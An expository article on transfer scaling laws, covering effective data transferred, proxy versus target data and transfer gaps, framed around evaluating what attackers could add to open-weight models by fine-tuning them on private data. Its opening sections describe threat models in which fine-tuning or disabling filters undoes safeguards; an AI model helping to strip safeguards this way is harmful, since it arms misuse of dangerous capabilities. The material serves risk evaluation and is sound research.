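# Effective Data Transferred and Transfer Scaling Laws: Estimating What Unavailable Data Would Add to a Model

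## What an evaluator can train on and what an attacker might

Transfer scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how much training on one kind of data helps a machine-learning model with another kind. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed one in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021), based on a quantity they called effective data transferred. This is the extra data of the second kind that a model of the same size would need to do equally well without training on the first kind. They intended the law to help with planning decisions, such as whether to spend money on collecting scarce data or on a larger model.

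The laws are also relevant to a problem in AI safety. Companies and governments test new models for dangerous capabilities before release, and they need to know what a model could do after someone else trains it further. Evaluators often cannot use the data that person might have, so they train on similar data that they are allowed to use and must then estimate what the missing data would have added.

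### The inability argument

Developers first pre-train a general-purpose model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months and gives the model broad knowledge. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a chosen and usually much smaller set of data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a developer fine-tuning a general model on radiological images. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can also fine-tune it. The public can download the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

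Before releasing a model, a developer may write a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The simplest kind is an inability argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents one for cyberattacks, whose central claim is that the system is not capable of the harmful act even without safeguards. If a model cannot find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, it doesn't matter whether it would refuse a request to find them.

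A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can rely on safeguards even if it can't show that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. Safeguards are much less of an option for open weights, because a user who has the weights can trivially disable any filter outside the model, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely more on showing that the model lacks a dangerous capability, and some try to prevent the model from acquiring it by removing hazardous material from the pre-training data. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason they could publish weights. *Pretraining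 data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found the method effective and selective in protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is the weak point of any inability argument, because testing a model as released doesn't show what it could do after further training. For that reason, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss for biology and hacking before the company released it. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a reported pre-release test of this kind. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), writing for the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, make the practice a general standard. They say evaluators should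 judge an open-weight model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues add a buffer for expected improvements, including those from later training with more than a tenth of the pre-training compute. The buffer is measured in compute and doesn't specify the training data, yet a model can learn very different things from different data with the same amount of compute.

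### Target data and proxy data

Some attackers may have better data than the evaluator. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open-weight model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They credit the last group with proprietary data and with expertise, money and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with its own unpublished database of software vulnerabilities. Ordinary users could benefit too, because such an actor can publish the modified model for them to run.

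Computing power may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of several thousand fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hinder an attacker. If data is the scarcer input, an estimate of what a model could become has to account for data the evaluator has never seen.

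Secrecy is one reason for the gap, and the law is another. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. An evaluator ordinarily cannot legally collect real examples to measure how much they would improve a model. Other data would be legal to collect but too dangerous to release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which measures how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, estimates dangerous capability partly from benign questions, because a dataset containing, for instance, instructions for weapons of mass destruction could not be released. The paper describes this substitute as imperfect.

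Target data comes from the domain of the capability being evaluated, and the evaluator is unable or not allowed to train on it. Proxy data is permitted data from a related domain that the evaluator uses instead. For example, if the capability is breaking into real systems, a private archive of unreported flaws would be target data, and exercises from public hacking competitions are proxy data.

The two differ in their distribution, meaning how often each kind of example appears. The word "numpy" often follows "import" in Python code but almost never does in newspaper English. Hernandez and colleagues chose text and code for their experiments because the two overlap somewhat but are still fairly different. Hacking exercises and real intrusions are probably related in a similar way. Both may involve the same type of programming error, but an exercise has a planted solution and a real system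 may have none.

### Loss, learning curves and power laws

Researchers usually measure how well a language model has learned a distribution by its cross-entropy loss. The model reads a passage it has not trained on and, before each token (a word or a piece of one), assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on that token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. Over a passage of n tokens, with p_i the probability given to the i-th correct token, the loss is the average:

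L = −(1/n) × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30 nats, and the average is about 1.03 nats. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, but this is impossible on real text because nobody can predict every next word.

A learning curve plots loss, or a test score, against the amount of training data. To draw one, an experimenter takes several copies of the same model, trains each on a different amount and tests them all on the same held-out material. Suppose the results are these:

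| Training examples | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.18 |
| 100,000 | 2.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 |

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the loss by about 0.79. The loss therefore follows a power law, L = A × D^(−b), where D is the amount of data, A is a constant and b is 0.1 in this invented case. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log L = log A − b log D, so the four points lie on a straight line with slope −b on log-log axes, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. On ordinary axes, they would form a curve that drops quickly and then flattens. The first 9,000 additional examples lower the loss by 0.82, and the last 900,000 lower it by only 0.52.

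A steeper line means that loss falls faster as data is added. Halving the loss takes about a thousand times the data with an exponent of 0.1, but about ten times with an exponent of 0.3. Measured curves often bend away from the straight line toward a floor, and researchers then add a constant to the formula, as Hernandez and colleagues did in some of their fits.

A scaling law is an empirical relation of this kind between the ingredients of training, such as data, model size and computing power, and the resulting performance. Experimenters find the exponent by training models and fitting a line to the results. The survey of earlier work in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) describes power laws in language models' loss that hold over several orders of magnitude, and comparable regularities for fine-tuning, where the benefit of pre-training is predictable but varies with the task.

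An evaluator can use such a law in two ways. The first is to predict the result of a large experiment from small ones. If the line in the example continued, training on ten million examples would bring the loss to 1.59. The second is to convert a loss back into an amount of data. A model with a loss of 2.52 on the same test performs as well as if it had trained on 100,000 examples, whatever it actually trained on. This conversion lets the evaluator state the value of one kind of data as a quantity of another.

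### Three gains

The gain is the improvement in a model's loss or test score from before fine-tuning to after. It is defined only for a specific set of training data and a specific test. A proxy test measures a related, permitted skill, and a target test measures the capability in question.

Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 hacking exercises for training, another set of exercises as a proxy test, and a small, guarded collection of real flaws as a target test. Fine-tuning on the training exercises raises the share of test exercises the model solves from 20% to 45%, and the share of real flaws it finds from 5% to 9%. An attacker has 10,000 records of real flaws and could train on those.

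| Gain | In the example | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| On the proxy test, from proxy data | 25 points | Any evaluator with proxy data |
| On the target test, from proxy data | 4 points | An evaluator who also has a target test |
| On the target test, from target data | Unknown | Someone with the target data |

The safety question concerns the last row, but the evaluator's measurements fill the other two. A reader can't tell which row a sentence such as "fine-tuning raised the model's hacking score by 25 points" belongs to, and may take the result for a limit on what an attacker could achieve, which the definitions don't support. Training on exercises might teach habits that help only in exercises. Training on real records might give the model knowledge that no exercise contains, or might add little because pre-training had already covered the same material.

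Much of the published evidence belongs in the first row. For example, Wallace and colleagues had many cryptography exercises in their training data but no real-world zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them). They call most of their tests benign proxies.

Measurements for the middle row require a target test but no target training data. This is sometimes feasible because a test can be far smaller than a training set and easier to guard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports such a measurement. Withholding viral proteins from a model's pre-training made it worse than an unfiltered model at predicting the effects of viral mutations. Fine-tuning the filtered model on data that the filter had allowed closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's performance before any fine-tuning. Permitted data can therefore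 restore a good part of a withheld capability, but this figure alone does not show how much more the viral data would have improved the model.

Research on scaling laws mostly reports loss, while tests for dangerous capabilities mostly report the share of tasks solved. A 0.2 nat fall in loss does not correspond to a fixed change in percentage points, so evaluators need a further measurement to convert a gain in one unit into a gain in the other.

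### Converting one kind of data into the other

Evaluators can already allow for data they lack by leaving a margin. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting capability thresholds conservatively enough that some improvement beyond the tested level would still be tolerable. A developer who leaves too narrow a margin may publish a model that an attacker can make dangerous, but a very wide margin will hold back models that would have been harmless. The right width depends on how much the target data would improve the model, which nobody has measured.

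The evaluator could estimate the attacker's gain with an exchange rate between proxy and target data. Let τ be the number of target examples that one proxy example is worth, for a given model, amount of data and performance measure. In the hacking example, suppose τ is 0.1, so ten exercises improve the model's result on the target test as much as one real record. The attacker's 10,000 records would then be worth 100,000 exercises. The evaluator has trained on that many and measured a gain of 4 points on the target test, so the estimate of the attacker's gain would also be 4 points.

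In general, write G_proxy(D) for the gain on the target test from D proxy examples and G_target(D) for the gain on the same test from D target examples. With a constant exchange rate,

G_target(D) = G_proxy(D/τ)

An attacker's 100,000 records would correspond to a million exercises. The evaluator has only a tenth as many exercises and would have to use a scaling law to extend the learning curve beyond its last measured point. An evaluator without a target test would also have to relate scores on the proxy test to scores on the target test.

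Measuring τ directly means training one copy of the model on each kind of data and comparing the results, which requires data the evaluator lacks. The evaluator must therefore estimate τ from mathematical theory and from experiments on other pairs of domains, such as English text and Python code, where researchers are free to use both kinds of data.

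## Effective data transferred: the 2021 definition and its power law

Hernandez and colleagues had billions of characters of both English text and Python code, so they could measure how much Python data pre-training on English was worth. Here Python is the target data and English is the related data, but the models learned from English in pre-training, whereas an evaluator normally uses proxy data for fine-tuning.

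### Two curves and the distance between them

To find the effective data transferred, D_T, an experimenter plots two learning curves for models of the same size, all tested on the same held-out target data. The models for the first curve train from scratch, with random initial weights, on different amounts of target data. For the second curve, the experimenter pre-trains a model on other data and then fine-tunes copies of it on different amounts of target data.

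In the previous section's invented from-scratch curve, the loss is 4.00 after 1,000 examples and 2.52 after 100,000. Suppose a pre-trained model of the same size reaches 2.52 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A model trained from scratch would need 99,000 more examples to match it, so D_T is 99,000.

In symbols, let D_F be the amount of fine-tuning data, L_scratch(D) the loss of a model trained from scratch on D target examples, and L_tuned(D_F) the loss of the pre-trained model after fine-tuning. The total effective data, D_E, is the amount that satisfies

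L_scratch(D_E) = L_tuned(D_F)

and the effective data transferred is what remains after subtracting the real data:

D_T = D_E − D_F

The effective data multiplier is D_E/D_F, which is 100 in this example.

On a graph of loss against data, D_E and D_F are two points with the same loss, and D_T is the horizontal distance between them. The gain from fine-tuning is a vertical distance, measured in loss. The two also have different baselines, because D_T compares a pre-trained model with one that had no pre-training.

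Estimating effective data from the from-scratch curve magnifies errors in the measured loss. If the curve follows a power law with exponent 0.1, a loss measurement that is 1% too high changes the estimate by about 10%. Where the curve has flattened to an exponent of 0.02, the same error changes it by about 40%. The method also needs a from-scratch curve that extends as far as D_E, which takes far more target data than the fine-tuning does.

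### Three ways to train a Python model

Hernandez and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, in three ways:

- from scratch on Python
- on English text, followed by fine-tuning on Python
- on an equal mix of English text and code in other programming languages, followed by fine-tuning on Python

The English text contained 24 billion characters from web pages, Wikipedia and books. The Python data contained 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, and the experimenters set aside 3% of this data for testing. The code in other languages contained 240 billion characters, about two thirds of it in C, Java, JavaScript and C++.

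Python was the only target. The largest model was about 10,000 times the size of the smallest, and the dataset sizes spanned the same range. The experimenters trained each model until more training no longer improved its loss on held-out code.

With a fixed, limited amount of Python data, enlarging a model trained from scratch soon stopped helping, because the model had already learned what it could from the data. The pre-trained models kept improving as they grew, though more slowly than they would have with plenty of Python. A larger model could make more use of what it had learned from English.

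Fine-tuning on 300 million characters of Python also gave a better loss than training from scratch on the same data with the same amount of compute, not counting the compute used for pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues thought it reasonable to leave that out for someone who already has a pre-trained model. This includes anyone who downloads open weights, even an attacker.

### The power law

The experimenters found a simple formula for D_T, but only when fine-tuning data was scarce. For each model size N, they estimated D(N), the amount of Python needed to bring a model within 1% of its performance with unlimited Python. They defined the low-data regime as fine-tuning datasets up to a tenth of D(N). This boundary is approximate because their estimates of D(N) were noisy. For the fine-tuned models, they loosened the criterion from 99% to 95% of the performance with unlimited Python, which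 they described as a judgment call.

Within the low-data regime, the measurements fitted

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F and D_T are in characters and N is the number of parameters (the model's weights), leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. The constants k, α and β came from the experiments:

| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
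| Half English text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The fit held over four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data. To get it, Hernandez and colleagues plotted the fraction of total effective data that came from transfer, D_T/D_E, after several other ways of plotting had given less regular results. They used a logit scale, which replaces a fraction f with log(f/(1 − f)) and so spreads out values close to 0 or 1. Since D_E is the sum of D_T and D_F, the logit of D_T/D_E is simply log(D_T/D_F), and the power law becomes

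log(D_T/D_F) = log k − (1 − α) log D_F + β log N

For a fixed amount of fine-tuning data, this is a straight line in log N with slope β. The experimenters drew one such line for each dataset size and found that each had a slope of about 0.38. They then fitted a second relation for how the lines shifted as the dataset grew.

In the low-data regime D_T is so much larger than D_F that D_E is almost equal to D_T. The multiplier is then approximately

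D_T/D_F = k × N^β / D_F^(1−α)

Since α is less than 1, the multiplier from pre-training falls as the fine-tuning dataset grows.

### An example with 40 million parameters

One figure in the paper illustrates the definition with a model of 40 million parameters that the experimenters pre-trained on English and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. For this model, N^0.38 is about 774 and D_F^0.18 is about 9.68, so

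D_T = 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

The multiplier is about 475. A model trained from scratch would need 475 times as much Python to do equally well.

In the caption of the same figure, D_T is approximately 1,000 times D_F, about twice what the formula gives. Some disagreement is normal because the formula is fitted across many models and dataset sizes, while the figure shows a single case. On a from-scratch curve with an exponent of 0.1, doubling the data would lower the loss by only about 7%. But an evaluator who used the formula to decide how much extra data to allow for could be wrong by a factor of two, even within the range of the experiments.

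Doubling the fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by 2^0.18, or 1.13:

| Fine-tuning data | D_T | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | 475 |
| 600,000 characters | 161 million | 269 |

The additional 300,000 characters raise the total effective data by about 19 million, so each new character is worth about 64 characters to a model trained from scratch, compared with an average of 475 for the first 300,000. Doubling the model's size instead would multiply D_T by 2^0.38, or 1.30. Because β is about twice α for English text, making the model ten times as large has about the same effect on D_T as using a hundred times as much fine-tuning data. To help choose between a larger model and more data, Hernandez and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of an existing dataset as a cheap way to estimate what further data would add.

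Dividing D_T by the amount of English text gives an average exchange rate, τ. For 142 million characters of Python and 24 billion characters of English, τ is about 0.006, so it took roughly 170 characters of English to replace one of Python. With 600,000 characters of fine-tuning data, τ would be 0.0067. Because τ changes with the amount of target data even when the model and the English text stay the same, an evaluator can't reuse a value measured at one dataset size for another.

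### What the exponents measure

β was 0.38 for both kinds of pre-training. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that it seems to depend only on the type of model and the target, and they suggested that it measures how well that type of model generalizes on the target distribution. They tested only one type of model and one target, however, so they could not check whether β changes with either.

"Scaling Laws for Transfer" interprets α as a measure of how close the pre-training data is to the target, where a smaller α means closer. If α were 0, D_T would be a fixed amount carried over from pre-training, and each character of fine-tuning data would add only one character to the total effective data. If α were 1, D_T would grow in proportion to the fine-tuning data, and the multiplier would never fall. A model that has already learned most of what it needs should be closer to α = 0.

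Code in other languages is closer to Python than English is, and adding it to the English pre-training data lowered α from 0.18 to 0.096, as expected. This is only one comparison, though, and α does not measure total transfer. The mixed pre-training data transferred more because its k was eleven times as large. For the 40-million-parameter model with 300,000 characters of Python, it gives a D_T of about 546 million characters, 3.8 times the figure for English alone. This ratio shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows, because α is smaller for the mixed data.

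Adding other programming languages, before any fine-tuning on Python, gave a roughly tenfold increase, which Hernandez and colleagues described as modest. They took it as evidence that training on Python is much better than training on other programming languages. They advised training entirely on the distribution of interest if possible, which an evaluator without target data cannot do.

For such an evaluator, α is probably the most useful of the three constants because it determines how much fine-tuning adds to a pre-trained model. The formula gives a D_T of zero when there is no fine-tuning data, which is wrong for a model that learned some Python in pre-training, so the experimenters set D_F to one character in that case. With this approximation, D_T is k × N^β before fine-tuning and D_F^α times as much afterward. Fine-tuning on 300,000 characters therefore multiplies effective data by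 about 9.7 after pre-training on English and by 3.4 after pre-training on the mix, whatever the size of the model. A model whose pre-training data is closer to the target data starts with more effective data, and fine-tuning multiplies it by less.

### Transfer in one direction

Hernandez and colleagues defined this proximity as directed, meaning that English may be closer to Python than Python is to English. They did not measure this asymmetry, because they never trained on Python and then fine-tuned on English. Later experiments support it, though they used other measures of transfer.

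In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much adding one language to a model's training helps or harms its performance in another, for every pair among 38 languages. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The benefit in one direction was almost uncorrelated with the benefit in the other (r = −0.11). Pairs that shared a script and a language family, such as French and Spanish, were much more symmetrical.

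Transfer can also help in one direction and harm in the other. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of question types that they generated from one collection of neuroscience papers. On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing an average question type with definitions raised accuracy on multi-step reasoning questions by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-step questions to a mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The two directions had effects of opposite sign in three of the 28 pairs of question types on this model and in four on another. Every mixture contained 6,000 examples, so some of the harm could come from losing the examples that the new questions displaced.

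These results make it risky to estimate an exchange rate from how similar two datasets look, because transfer is often stronger in one direction than the other, and a symmetric similarity score can't capture that difference. The results also show a limit of the 2021 formula, which cannot describe related data that makes a model worse because D_T is always positive when k is positive.

### An estimate for a model the size of GPT-3

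GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, could perform many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues used their formula to suggest why. With D_F set to one character, they estimated that a model of this size pre-trained on English would perform as well on Python as one trained from scratch on 370 million characters of Python. The rounded constants in the table give about 360 million (19,000 × 175,000,000,000^0.38).

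Another 300 characters of Python, about the length of a few examples in a prompt, would multiply the effective data by 2.8. After pre-training on text and code, the starting figure would be 4.1 billion characters, and the same 300 characters would multiply it by only 1.7 because α is smaller. The experimenters said they had expected adding other programming languages to make more than a tenfold difference.

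They warned that the calculation was relatively speculative. They had applied the formula to models two orders of magnitude larger, and datasets five orders of magnitude smaller, than those in their experiments. They had also treated text in a prompt as equivalent to text used for fine-tuning, although a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. They tested no model of GPT-3's size, so the 370 million illustrates the formula and was not measured.

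### Python hidden in the English text

Web text contains some code. If the English dataset included enough Python, the models could have learned Python directly from it, and D_T would partly measure how much code the dataset contained. This was a reasonable suspicion because, before any fine-tuning, the larger models performed about as well as if they had been trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the English dataset.

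Hernandez and colleagues added a known amount of Python, 0.3% of the dataset, to the text and repeated the pre-training, rather than trying to count the Python already there. If the original result had come from Python making up 0.3% of the text, this addition would have doubled the amount of Python and should have doubled the effective data. The effective data rose by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of what they had measured was transfer from English.

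The control makes it unlikely that the models had simply learned from 0.3% Python hidden in their pre-training data, with each character adding one character of effective data. It is weaker evidence against a smaller amount having a larger effect per character. The added Python increased effective data by 3.5 times its own size, and at that rate a hidden 0.09% would account for the original result. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have a similar difficulty, since a model's pre-training data may contain target data that nobody has identified.

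### When pre-training gets in the way

Pre-training hurt models with a million parameters once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. Some of the small pre-trained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times D(N). In these cases the total effective data is smaller than the real fine-tuning data, so D_T is negative and the power law fails.

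Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification because the weights seemed to have hardened so that they adapted poorly to new data. They compared pre-training in these cases to a bad starting point that the model had trouble leaving. Better settings might have solved the problem, but the researchers did not investigate this. They also thought large models might behave differently.

Larger models can show the same effect. Longpre and colleagues compared training from scratch in one language with fine-tuning a multilingual model, both at 2 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but the from-scratch model overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The compute needed to reach this crossover grew with model size N as N^1.65. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the number of tokens at the crossover grew as about N^0.65,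 and larger models kept the advantage of pre-training for longer.

Other researchers have asked whether more pre-training makes a model harder to adapt. They compare pre-trained models with each other rather than with models trained from scratch, so they do not measure D_T, but their results bear on the proposed cause. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive versions of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They tuned the learning rate for each version, so a poor learning rate does not explain the drop. They found no such effect in 7-billion-parameter models, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

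Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested how the effect depends on model size. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. At intervals they copied each model, trained the copy on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. More pre-training helped at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. This decline began later in larger models, after a number of training tokens that grew as N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters. Extrapolating this trend puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion, which agrees with the results for OLMo. The changes were small, at a percent or two for the larger models.

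There is also some support for the suggestion that better settings might help. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks a model's weights slightly at every training step, and developers commonly set it to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different weight decay values and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Higher values generally gave better results after fine-tuning, sometimes even when they had made the pre-trained model worse. In most of their models, the best value for reasoning tasks was 1.0. The developer chooses this setting during pre-training, so someone who downloads the finished weights cannot change it.

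Ossification is unlikely to protect much against the attackers in the previous section. A private archive of software flaws or laboratory records would probably be tiny compared with the 144 billion tokens at which training from scratch began to outperform pre-training, and pre-training helps most when data is that scarce.

### Beyond English and Python

Hernandez and colleagues listed many reasons for caution, including that they had measured transfer only to Python and did not know whether a power law would fit other pairs of domains. In *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos (2023) reviewed dozens of papers and found no simple universal law for transfer between arbitrary tasks. Performance on one task predicts performance on another reasonably well if the tasks are similar, but the details of the model and its training settings matter a great deal if they are very different.

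The 2021 experiments trained models only to predict the next token in raw text. They did not cover supervised learning, in which a model trains on labeled examples, or reinforcement learning, in which it tries things and receives a score. An attacker could use either. The experimenters took most of their settings from earlier work on training models from scratch on English and tried only a handful of other learning rates. On the smallest datasets, training ended before the learning rate had finished its planned initial rise, which could have distorted the results. Those datasets lie within the low-data regime, where the formula fits best.

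A further step separates D_T from a gain in loss. Hernandez and colleagues proposed taking an existing formula for the loss of models trained from scratch and putting D_T in place of the amount of data:

L ≈ [(N_C/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C/D_T]^α_D

Here N_C, D_C, α_N and α_D are constants that describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With reliable values for them, an experimenter could calculate loss directly from model size and the amount of fine-tuning data. But the formula fit the from-scratch Python runs too poorly to use. The law therefore gives only an amount of data, and the experimenter still needs a measured curve to convert it into loss.

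Researchers still use this conversion with their own curves. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) measured a reference curve for models with 150 million parameters and used it to express improvements in loss as amounts of target data. Mixing ordinary web text back into fine-tuning improved loss as much as using up to 1.87 times as much target data. All of their conversions fall between measured points on the curve, which avoids the extrapolation in the GPT-3 estimate.

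The 2021 law also has no term for the amount of pre-training data, because Hernandez and colleagues did not vary it. The law describes how D_T changes with target data and model size, but an evaluator would want to know how it changes as proxy data accumulates. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the definition of D_T but makes it a power law in the amount of data from other domains, with separate constants for each target. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) directly fits the loss on the target as a function of the amounts of pre-training and fine-tuning data.

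## The transfer gap: when more related data stops helping

Formulas that predict error on the target directly can include a floor, a level below which more related data cannot reduce the error. For example, a model could learn everything about Python that English text can teach and still write poor Python. Hernandez and colleagues instead predicted the error through D_T, the effective data transferred.

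In the simplest version, the amount of target data stays fixed while an experimenter adds source data, the related data that a model learns from first. The error on the target then follows

error ≈ a × n^(−α) + C

where n is the amount of source data and a, α and C are constants. As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the error approaches C, the transfer gap. No amount of further source data removes this part of the error. An evaluator's proxy data plays the part of source data.

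*A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer* (Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2021) proposed this law for image recognition. Software can render any number of labeled images without human effort, but a network trained on them may still do badly on photographs. Mikami and colleagues wanted to predict when rendering more images would be a waste of time.

### Three requirements and a formula

Let n be the number of synthetic images in pre-training, s the number of photographs in fine-tuning, and L(n, s) the resulting test error. In a preliminary experiment, Mikami and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on synthetic images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Adding synthetic images helped less and less. Adding photographs lowered the error along a straight line on log-log axes, however many synthetic images the network had seen.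 From these results they drew three requirements:

- With unlimited photographs, the error falls to zero for any amount of pre-training.
- With unlimited synthetic images and a fixed number of photographs, the error settles at a constant.
- Without pre-training, the error follows a power law, B × s^(−β).

(For simplicity they left out irreducible error, such as that caused by wrong labels, which would add a constant.)

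A separate term for pre-training, as in A × n^(−α) + B × s^(−β), would break the requirement that unlimited photographs bring the error to zero, because the term in n would remain. The simplest alternative is to let pre-training change the coefficient of the power law in s, so that L(n, s) = g(n) × s^(−β). Since the error levels off as n grows, g(n) must fall toward a positive constant. They chose g(n) = δ(γ + n^(−α)), which gives

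L(n, s) = δ(γ + n^(−α)) × s^(−β)

Here α is the pre-training exponent and β is the fine-tuning exponent. In Hernandez and colleagues' formula for D_T, α is instead the exponent on fine-tuning data and β is the exponent on model size.

When s is fixed, the formula reduces to the simple law, with a transfer gap of C = δγ × s^(−β). The gap therefore depends on the two domains and shrinks as the amount of target data grows.

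Other formulas also meet the requirements. For example, pre-training could change the fine-tuning exponent instead of the coefficient. The formula also gives an infinite error at n = 0, which later work fixes by replacing n with n + 1.

Whether the two effects multiply or add depends on which weights fine-tuning can change. Earlier theoretical work considered networks in which most layers stay frozen after pre-training. Fine-tuning cannot correct errors in the frozen layers, so the error bound adds one term for source data to one for target data. If fine-tuning updates every weight, pre-training provides only a starting point, and enough target data can correct whatever the model learned badly. An evaluator who freezes most of a model could therefore find an error floor that an attacker who retrains all of it would not face.

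Mikami and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error with the same multiplicative form. The proof covers a two-layer network on a regression task, with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their pre-trained values. The constant that corresponds to γ becomes arbitrarily small as the network gets wider, so the theorem supports multiplying the two effects better than it supports interpreting the gap as a distance between domains.

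### From rendered rooms to photographs

For the main experiments, Mikami and colleagues rendered rooms containing about ten objects each, with random textures, lighting and camera positions. They pre-trained networks on 1,000 to 64,000 of these images, using four tasks, including detecting objects and estimating the angle of surfaces. They then fine-tuned every weight on 1% of one of three photograph collections. That 1% was about 12,000 images for classification, 1,000 for object detection and 200 for labeling each pixel. The simple law closely fitted most combinations of tasks, and in two further tests it still held with as many as 1.28 million synthetic images.

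To test the full formula, they varied the fine-tuning set from 2% to 64% of ImageNet. One set of constants fitted all the results: a pre-training exponent of 0.544, a fine-tuning exponent of 0.322, γ = 0.478 and δ = 41.8. These constants give the following errors:

| Photographs for fine-tuning | Error after 1,000 synthetic images | Error after unlimited synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of ImageNet (about 25,000) | 80% | 77% |
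| 64% of ImageNet (about 800,000) | 26% | 25% |

Almost all of the remaining error is transfer gap. Synthetic images lower it by a few percentage points at most, while 32 times as many photographs reduce it by two thirds. An experimenter who saw only the first row, where adding synthetic images barely changes the error, might wrongly conclude that the network was close to the best it could do.

The constants do not describe a network without pre-training. With n + 1 in place of n, the formula gives an impossible error of 237% for 2% of ImageNet.

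Mikami and colleagues suggested using the simple law to decide whether to produce more data. Suppose a network's error is 30% and the task allows at most 10%. If the transfer gap is 15%, more images of the same kind will never be enough, and the experimenter should change how the software renders them. If the gap is 8%, the error above the gap has to fall from 22 points to 2, a factor of 11. That takes 121 times as many images if the pre-training exponent is 0.5, but 26 billion times as many if it is 0.1.

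They found that larger networks had smaller gaps, roughly following a power law in network size. More varied images usually reduced the gap too. Putting several objects in a scene and randomizing the lights and backgrounds all helped, but adding textures to the objects made the gap larger, probably because the networks learned to recognize objects by texture instead of shape. More realistic or more complex proxy data therefore does not always reduce the gap.

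The individual constants are less certain than the close fit suggests. With only seven amounts of pre-training data per curve, quite different pairs of a and α gave nearly identical curves, so Mikami and colleagues fixed a at 0.48 throughout. They tested only ResNet image networks, not transformers.

### Plateaus in materials science and robotics

Researchers have since found the same flattening in other fields. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that image-recognition error approached a lower limit as pre-training data grew, at several model sizes. Materials scientists have tested the law most widely, because they can simulate a material far more cheaply than they can make and measure it.

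In *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications*, Yoshida, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) pre-trained networks on 43 simulated properties of polymers and fine-tuned them to predict 61 properties measured in laboratories. Of the 2,623 pairs of simulated and measured properties, 635 improved notably as simulated data increased, and fewer than 7% showed clear harm. In most pairs, more simulated data made no clear difference.

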